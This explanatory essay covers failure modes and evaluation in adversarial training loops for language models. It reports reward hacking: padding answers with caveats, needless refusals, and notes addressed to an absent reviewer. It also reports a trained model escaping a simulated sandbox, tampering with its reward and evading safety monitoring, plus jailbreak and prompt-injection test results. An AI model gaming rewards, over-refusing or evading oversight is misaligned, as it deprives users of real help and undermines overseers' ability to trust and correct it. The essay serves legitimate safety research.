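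Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they instead give the same wrong answer to 15% of the questions and each errs alone on another 5%, they agree on 90%, which gives a κ of 0.71. When the second model checks the first by answering the same questions, it answers correctly on only a quarter of the first model's mistakes, whereas an unrelated model would do so on 80% of them.

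Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable. If this trend continues, choosing a judge from another company will be a weaker safeguard against this bias than it seems.

Training against a critic increases the share of faults that the critic can't see, because it removes mainly the ones it can. Suppose the learner's medical summaries contain 100 faults and the critic can recognise 80 of them. If training removes nine in ten of the recognisable faults and none of the others, 8 recognisable faults and 20 hidden ones remain. The hidden share has risen from 20% to 71%, but the critic, and any second judge with the same blind spots, will now rate the summaries as nearly free of faults.

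Critic feedback may be going wrong if the critic and the judge agree more and more often while accuracy on an outside check doesn't improve. To find out why, a trainer can insert several kinds of known faults into good summaries and see which kinds both models miss. For example, the trainer could randomly change numbers from the abstract in some summaries and leave out the comparison group in others.

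There is less evidence about what to do next. Tayal and colleagues report that debate among different kinds of models has improved mathematical reasoning. It seems reasonable to choose a second judge with low κ on the task itself, even if it is slightly less accurate. A program or a source text is better still, since its errors have no particular reason to match a language model's.

### Scores that rise while quality does not

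A judge's score depends on quality and also on features that merely accompany it, such as length, confident wording or a tidy format. At first, the learner can raise its score by improving quality or by changing these features. Once quality becomes hard to improve further, changing the features is the easier way to raise the score.

Reward hacking can happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit essays in response to scores and comments from a judge that used the same underlying model. Over successive edits, the judge's scores diverged from human ratings, which didn't improve as much. The size of the gap depended on the model's size and on whether the editing model and the judge shared the conversation history. A simple precaution is therefore to show the judge only the current answer.

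Judges can also reward answers that contain no solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a stored correct one, which should be easy. Many accepted a reply that was only a phrase announcing a solution, or even a single punctuation mark. In one training run, the learner came to exploit this and stopped solving problems. The researchers then trained a new judge with added examples of cut-off answers labelled as wrong, and it made far fewer such mistakes. This fix addresses only a weakness the trainer already knows about, so the learner may still exploit another.

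Rewards that seem to encourage caution have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward that was meant to encourage honesty during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model raised its reward by adding many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. It also began to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a version from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks. A learner rewarded for caution could likewise add so many warnings to its summary of the dulaglutide trial that parents can't tell what the trial found.

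Refusing is another easy way to collect reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to answer questions about images, some harmless and some risky. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger Qwen model judged whether the trained model was exploiting the reward, and used a scale of 0 to 10 to compare its answers with those from before reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on questions with a clear right response.

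| Reward | 2 billion parameters: exploiting answers | Change in quality | 32 billion parameters: exploiting answers | Change in quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Form only | 42.6% | −0.98 | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | +0.21 | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With the form-only reward, training steadily raised the reward while answer quality fell. The larger model exploited this reward less often, but its quality still fell, and 54.9% of its answers were worse than before. Improving the reward helped more than using a larger model. Models exploited both rewards more often on borderline questions, where refusing is sometimes right.

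More detailed rewards didn't always help either. A third version also checked, again by keyword, whether the answer mentioned things visible in the image. At 2 billion parameters, this raised the share of exploiting answers from 25.5% to 27.7%, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on borderline questions. The model could earn the extra reward by mentioning plausible objects. On questions about charts, where a language model checked the meaning of the evidence instead of its keywords, the extra check reduced exploitation.

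Yao and colleagues recommend tracking the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of exploiting answers among those whose reward has risen since before reinforcement learning. If 30% of all answers exploit the reward but 45% of those with an increased reward do, the increases went disproportionately to exploiting answers. The researchers take this as evidence that training creates failures. It is suggestive, but the measure doesn't check whether the earlier answer to the same question was sound. A trainer can check this by counting the questions whose answers were good before training and bad after it.

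The choice of algorithm may also affect how quickly a learner exploits a bad reward. In an extreme test, one exact refusal scored 5 and every other answer scored −1. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is that refusal. RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others, gives it an advantage of 6, and that advantage grows without limit as the reward grows. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the advantage is about 2.6 however large the reward is. In the experiments, about half of the answers from GRPO-trained models exploited the reward, compared with two thirds for RLOO. But GRPO also learned more slowly at the smallest scale, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

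The large judge in this study belongs to the same model family as the learners, and the main results were not checked against human ratings. Still, the same pattern appears in other loops, including self-rewarding models whose answers keep getting longer. Developers can detect it early by using a judge that plays no part in training, or by having the critic score a few deliberately bad answers, such as an empty one, one padded with disclaimers, and a needless refusal. If any of these scores as well as a good answer, the learner will probably start producing answers like it eventually.

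### Opponents that stop opposing each other

An attacker and a learner can fail as a pair even if the judge is accurate. The easiest failure to observe is when one side overpowers the other. Once every attack fails, for example, the attacker has nothing to learn from. Self-RedTeam's learner overpowered its own attacker but still failed against attacks from WildJailbreak.

The remedy is to freeze the learner and train a new attacker against it. The newest attacker in SEAS exposed weaknesses that the first one could no longer find. Training the weaker side for longer may also help. TriPlay-RL, for example, trains its attacker for four times as many steps as its learner in each cycle.

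Cycling is better understood in theory. Let x measure how strongly the attacker favours one type of attack over another, and let y measure how strongly the learner prepares for it. The learner gains x · y and the attacker loses the same amount. If both take a step of size η in the direction that helps them, then

new x = x − η · y

new y = y + η · x

Squaring and adding gives

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²) · (x² + y²)

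The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where the attacker mixes both types and the learner prepares equally for each. Both models keep improving against their current opponent, but every step moves the pair further from equilibrium. The attacker drops an attack once the learner has prepared for it, the learner then forgets that defence, and the attack returns. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows tenfold in about 460 steps.

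Real language models can learn many defences at once, so they need not behave like this simple game. AdvGame became much less safe when its training data came from the latest models instead of averaged models. This could be a sign of cycling, since averaging is a standard way to dampen cycles, but averaging also reduces other kinds of instability. In SEAS, the final learner still resisted the oldest attacker after three rounds, which is evidence against cycling. Cycling in these loops is a reasonable worry, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

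A trainer can test for it by keeping every version of both models and trying each attacker against each learner. In a healthy run, later learners resist all the earlier attackers. If an old attack works again on a newer learner, the natural response is to add old attackers to the training mix, as Bricman proposes for oversight leagues.

Tacit collusion, in which two models settle into exchanges that earn reward without teaching either of them anything, is also mostly hypothetical. It is conceivable when the models share weights. In Self-RedTeam, the two roles earn the same total reward from an obvious attack that is refused as from a clever attack that succeeds. Training therefore favors the harder contest only because it treats the two roles separately. The shared Llama model often refused to attack, but its earlier safety training explains this better than collusion does.

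A cooperative critic and its learner have a more direct incentive to exploit a bias in the judge, because both can gain from it. Li and colleagues warn of this but don't report a case.

One test for collusion is to replace one partner with an independently trained model. If the scores drop sharply, the pair may have learned behavior that works only between them. But Kim and colleagues showed that a good critic also becomes more useful to the particular learner it trained with, so a drop doesn't prove collusion. An outside judge has to decide whether the pair's answers are actually better.

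### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

All the failures above waste training or make the learner worse at the task it is being trained on. A model that learns to exploit its judge may also behave worse elsewhere, possibly because training reinforces a general tendency to get the reward by whatever means work that carries over to tasks the trainer never considered.

An earlier Anthropic study found signs of this when researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model went on to deceive and sabotage, and instructions that strictly forbade cheating made this more likely. Developers therefore still need a sound judge, even if the prompt forbids cheating.

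Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a larger experiment, run after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed. To test this, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that it knew to be exploitable. An environment is a task together with the program or model that assigns the reward.

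The researchers then placed the model in simulated scenarios, where another language model produced the results of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved this way to the same degree.

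The comparison with the earlier version is convincing evidence that the training caused the change. But the flawed environments were deliberately concentrated in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many it would take to produce the effect in an ordinary training run. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

Some models also seem more susceptible than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models cheated more on exploits they hadn't seen, whether or not the instructions asked them to. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to cheat. These experiments test whether one kind of cheating leads to another, a much narrower generalization than the one in Anthropic's simulations.

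The notes to an absent reviewer were an early sign that a habit had spread from tasks with a reviewer to tasks without one. Such traces are worth searching for automatically, but people also have to act on them. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for exploitable rewards, broken tasks or other faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

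Anthropic now reinstates a flagged environment only after someone has fixed it, and it believes these repairs prevented worse behaviour. The simulations are consistent with that view, though no one has trained the same production model with and without the repairs. Testing the finished model is not enough. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that its audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that try to elicit misbehaviour directly, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

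An attacker–learner–critic loop creates training tasks automatically, so it can create exploitable ones faster than people can review them. If the judge of the medical summaries turns out to accept empty reassurances, it is safer to return to a version of the learner from before it learned to exploit this weakness, because correcting the judge alone may not be enough.

### From symptom to first test

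Several causes can produce the same symptom. The tests in the table are inexpensive ways to start telling them apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques sound sensible, but accuracy stays flat or falls | The feedback adds no information | Count the four kinds of change, then compare revision with the same number of fresh attempts |
| The learner revises almost nothing | It has learned to copy its first attempt, or a rule keeps every answer | Give it answers with obvious, known faults |
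| The learner revises almost everything | The instruction pushes it to change | Give it correct answers and a neutral instruction |
| Its own scores rise over rounds, but an outside judge's don't | Self-preference, or selection of lucky scores | Score the final answers again without the history |
| The critic and the judge agree more, but outside accuracy stands still | Shared blind spots | Insert known faults and see which ones both models miss |
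| Reward rises along with length, caveats or stock phrases | The judge rewards surface features | Score empty and padded answers |
| Reward and refusals rise together | Refusing is the easiest way to earn reward | Send harmless requests that look risky |
| The learner beats its attacker nearly every time | The attacker has fallen behind, or the two have stopped competing | Train a new attacker against the frozen learner |
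| Attacks that had stopped working succeed again | Cycling | Play every saved attacker against every saved learner |
| Scores collapse when one partner is replaced | Collusion, or useful specialisation | Have an outside judge compare the pair's answers with those from before joint training |
| The learner addresses a grader that the task doesn't mention | Reward hacking is spreading | Pause training and test the learner on simulated tasks where cheating would pay |

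## Testing whether the learner has improved

Papers on these loops often report how often the learner fails against its own attacker, according to its own critic or judge. Suppose this rate falls from 16% to 2% for the medical summaries. At the start, the learner failed on 20% of the attacker's requests and the critic caught 80% of the failures, which gives the 16%. Several changes could explain the 2%:

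- The learner improved. It now fails 2.5% of the time, and the critic still catches 80% of the failures.
- The faults became harder for the critic to see. The learner still fails 20% of the time, but the critic catches only a tenth of the failures.
- The attacker got stuck. The learner fails on 2.5% of the few requests that the attacker keeps sending, and on 20% of everything else.

The score alone can't distinguish these cases. In SEAS, for example, the final learner rarely failed against the first attacker but usually failed against the newest one.

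### A test plan

To find out which explanation is right, a team has to change the attacker, the judge and the queries. It should also run the same tests on the learner as it was before training, and decide in advance what counts as passing.

1. Unfamiliar attackers. At least one attacker should have supplied no training data. For the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker kept out of training wrote half of the prompts. An attacker from another organisation is better still.
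2. An unrelated judge. A model from a different family scores the answers, preferably one that makes different mistakes on this task.
3. A human audit. People check a random sample, including answers that every automatic judge passed.
4. Harmless look-alikes. For the medical summaries, these could be abstracts of trials that did find weight loss. A learner that has merely learned to avoid the subject will leave the finding out.
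5. General ability. The learner repeats tests of unrelated skills, such as mathematics and following instructions.
6. An adapted attacker. The team freezes the finished learner, trains a new attacker against it and measures the failure rate again.

Safety scores can mislead unless the learner is also tested on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on the most serious biology requests, GPT-5.4 avoided an unsafe answer 96.1% of the time and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%. But GPT-5.4 also refused about 30% of harmless biology requests, while Sol refused only about 1%.

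Tests of general ability need controls too. Long answers tend to score well on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 trailed GPT-5.2 by 2 points before this correction and by 6.3 points after it. Cheating can also inflate a score. The evaluation organisation METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it did not consider the result a robust measure of ability.

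### How many trials are enough

If the learner's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the learner has no failures in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

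These limits are too optimistic if the trials resemble each other. Suppose the 3,000 queries are 100 different requests, each reworded 30 times. With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between their results, the test is worth roughly

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

If results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.4%. If all versions of a request pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%.

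The repaired Gemma model that Skye and Eam tested gave harmful help in 1 of 663 judgements, but these came from only 221 questions, each graded three times. Treating the judgements as independent gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the rate of harmful help, whereas counting questions gives about 2%. The 25 needless refusals in 348 judgements likewise came from only 116 questions. The true rate of needless refusals could plausibly be from 4% to 13%, so it isn't certain that the model exceeded the 5-point limit.

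A clean result also applies only to the kind of situation tested. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks on which they could cheat by attacking a decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test involved only two planted services.

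### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

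A learner with no failures in 3,000 trials could still have a failure rate of nearly 0.1%, which would give it a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The 0.05% and 3.8% figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol under attack from GPT-Red. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 3.8% as the share of "stronger" prompt injections that still succeed. OpenAI's figures support the number, but the description is imprecise. According to the Astra card, the defence rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so 3.77% succeeded against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also gives 3.77% for Sol, taken from an August addition to the GPT-5.6 card.

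The 0.05% figure covers direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but not instructions planted in outside material. Both figures are averages over all attempts in OpenAI's test scenarios, and TechRepublic notes that they aren't the probability of a breach in a real product.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula gives. The formula's figure is too high if some targets are much weaker than others. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed against 3.8% of targets and never against the rest. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is then 3.8%, not 98%. Repeating much the same attack also makes the formula's figure too high, because an attack that failed once will probably fail again.

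An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Suppose the chance of success per attempt starts at 0.05% and doubles after every 250 failures. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 85%, instead of the 39% the formula gives. People also share attacks that work, so one success can make everyone else's next attempt much more likely to succeed. The formula is therefore likely to overstate the danger from a simple script and understate the danger from a determined person.

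Measuring success at several attempt limits is better than extrapolating from one attempt. OpenAI does this in its conversational jailbreak tests, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. But the grader must then also be right every time, which is why OpenAI expects results to vary more at high attempt limits. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would report at least one failure in 63% of 1,000-attempt tests, even if the learner were perfect. People should therefore confirm each reported failure, which takes little work when failures are rare.

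### What outside and adaptive tests have found

Several models and defences that did well on fixed tests did worse against new or adaptive attackers. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injections through connected apps, but OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.000 on the fixed test. The security company Gray Swan then tested it with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

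Astra's improvement was smaller on this outside test than against GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success rate on indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, their success rate would be 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a drop by a factor of about 3.5. The tests differ in other ways, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so some of the larger gain against GPT-Red is probably specific to that kind of attacker.

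Anthropic's safety filters held up better, but not completely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An updated version performed similarly on synthetic tests and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%.

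Anthropic then invited the public to attack the defence. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is a low success rate for so much effort, but a defence against catastrophic misuse must also stop the attackers who don't give up.

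Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access led outside testers to more sophisticated discoveries. The company gave government testers early prototypes and several versions of its models, including completely unprotected ones. For an attacker–learner–critic loop, testing the learner with and without outside filters would also show how much of the safety comes from the learner itself.

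Simulated tests can also be too pessimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT, reports that the score on simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for the new one. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses. The simulations deliberately use difficult cases, which may be too rare in ordinary use for the trial to detect a change. OpenAI planned to keep monitoring and investigate the difference, which seems wiser than trusting either result alone.

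### People and automated testers

Automated testers now search much faster than people when the goal is clear. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anvil, an automated tester that Anthropic built on Claude. By Anthropic's account, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology test combinations and tied in the other. It also found its first substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

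The ratio of 235 is based on only two first discoveries, so luck could have changed it considerably. But the biology results support the same conclusion. In an earlier bounty programme, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions. GPT-Red also did much better than human testers in its contest.

These comparisons favour automation because someone had already defined what counted as a success. People are more useful for finding faults that the reward doesn't cover. For example, outside testers of GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. An attacker rewarded for drawing out dangerous instructions would not have been rewarded for reporting this.

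OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted in 2024 that automated testers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Newer systems are much stronger, but people still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. People and models also exposed different weaknesses in the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues.

A sensible approach is to have people look for faults first, without a fixed list, and then have an automated attacker search for variations on what they found. For the medical summaries, doctors might notice that the learner leaves out side effects. The team could then add this omission to the faults the attacker tries to trigger.

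### Spending a few hundred human labels

Human labels are most useful where the automatic judges are least reliable. Suppose a team has the budget for experts to check 600 summaries. It could use 100 of these checks before training, on 50 summaries that the critic passed and 50 that it flagged. That is enough to reveal a very poor critic while it is still easy to replace.

After training, the critic and an unrelated judge score 10,000 new summaries. The team sorts them by verdict and has experts check a random sample from each group. The faults in this example are invented.

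| Verdicts | Summaries | Checked by people | Faults found | Estimated faults in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both judges passed | 9,300 | 300 | 6 | 186 |
| The judges disagreed | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Both judges flagged | 200 | 50 | 45 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 | 91 | 566 |

The estimated failure rate is 5.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.1% to 7.2%. A simple random sample would need about 850 labels to be equally precise. Without weighting the groups, the estimate would be 91 out of 450, or 20%, which is far too high because the team deliberately checked more of the suspicious answers.

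About a third of the estimated faults are in summaries that both judges passed, so automatic scores alone would have missed them. This group also accounts for most of the uncertainty, because each of the six faults found there represents 31 in the full set. If the team can collect more labels, most of them should be for summaries in this group.

Summaries on which the judges disagree are the most useful for learning why a judge fails. In the example, experts find a fault in 40% of these summaries, compared with 2% of those that both judges passed. The experts' labels also show which judge is more often right. The summaries that both judges flagged need the fewest checks, mainly to confirm that the faults are real.

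A second expert uses the last 50 labels to recheck some of the summaries without seeing the first expert's verdicts. If the two disagree on 10% of them, a measured difference of 1 percentage point between learners may be due more to differences in the experts' judgment than to the learners. Neither expert should see the critic's verdict before giving their own, because a persuasive but false criticism could influence them.

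The team can use the 450 audited summaries to improve the critic, but the next test will then need newly labelled summaries. A critic trained on those 450 will do well on them even if it still misses the same faults elsewhere.
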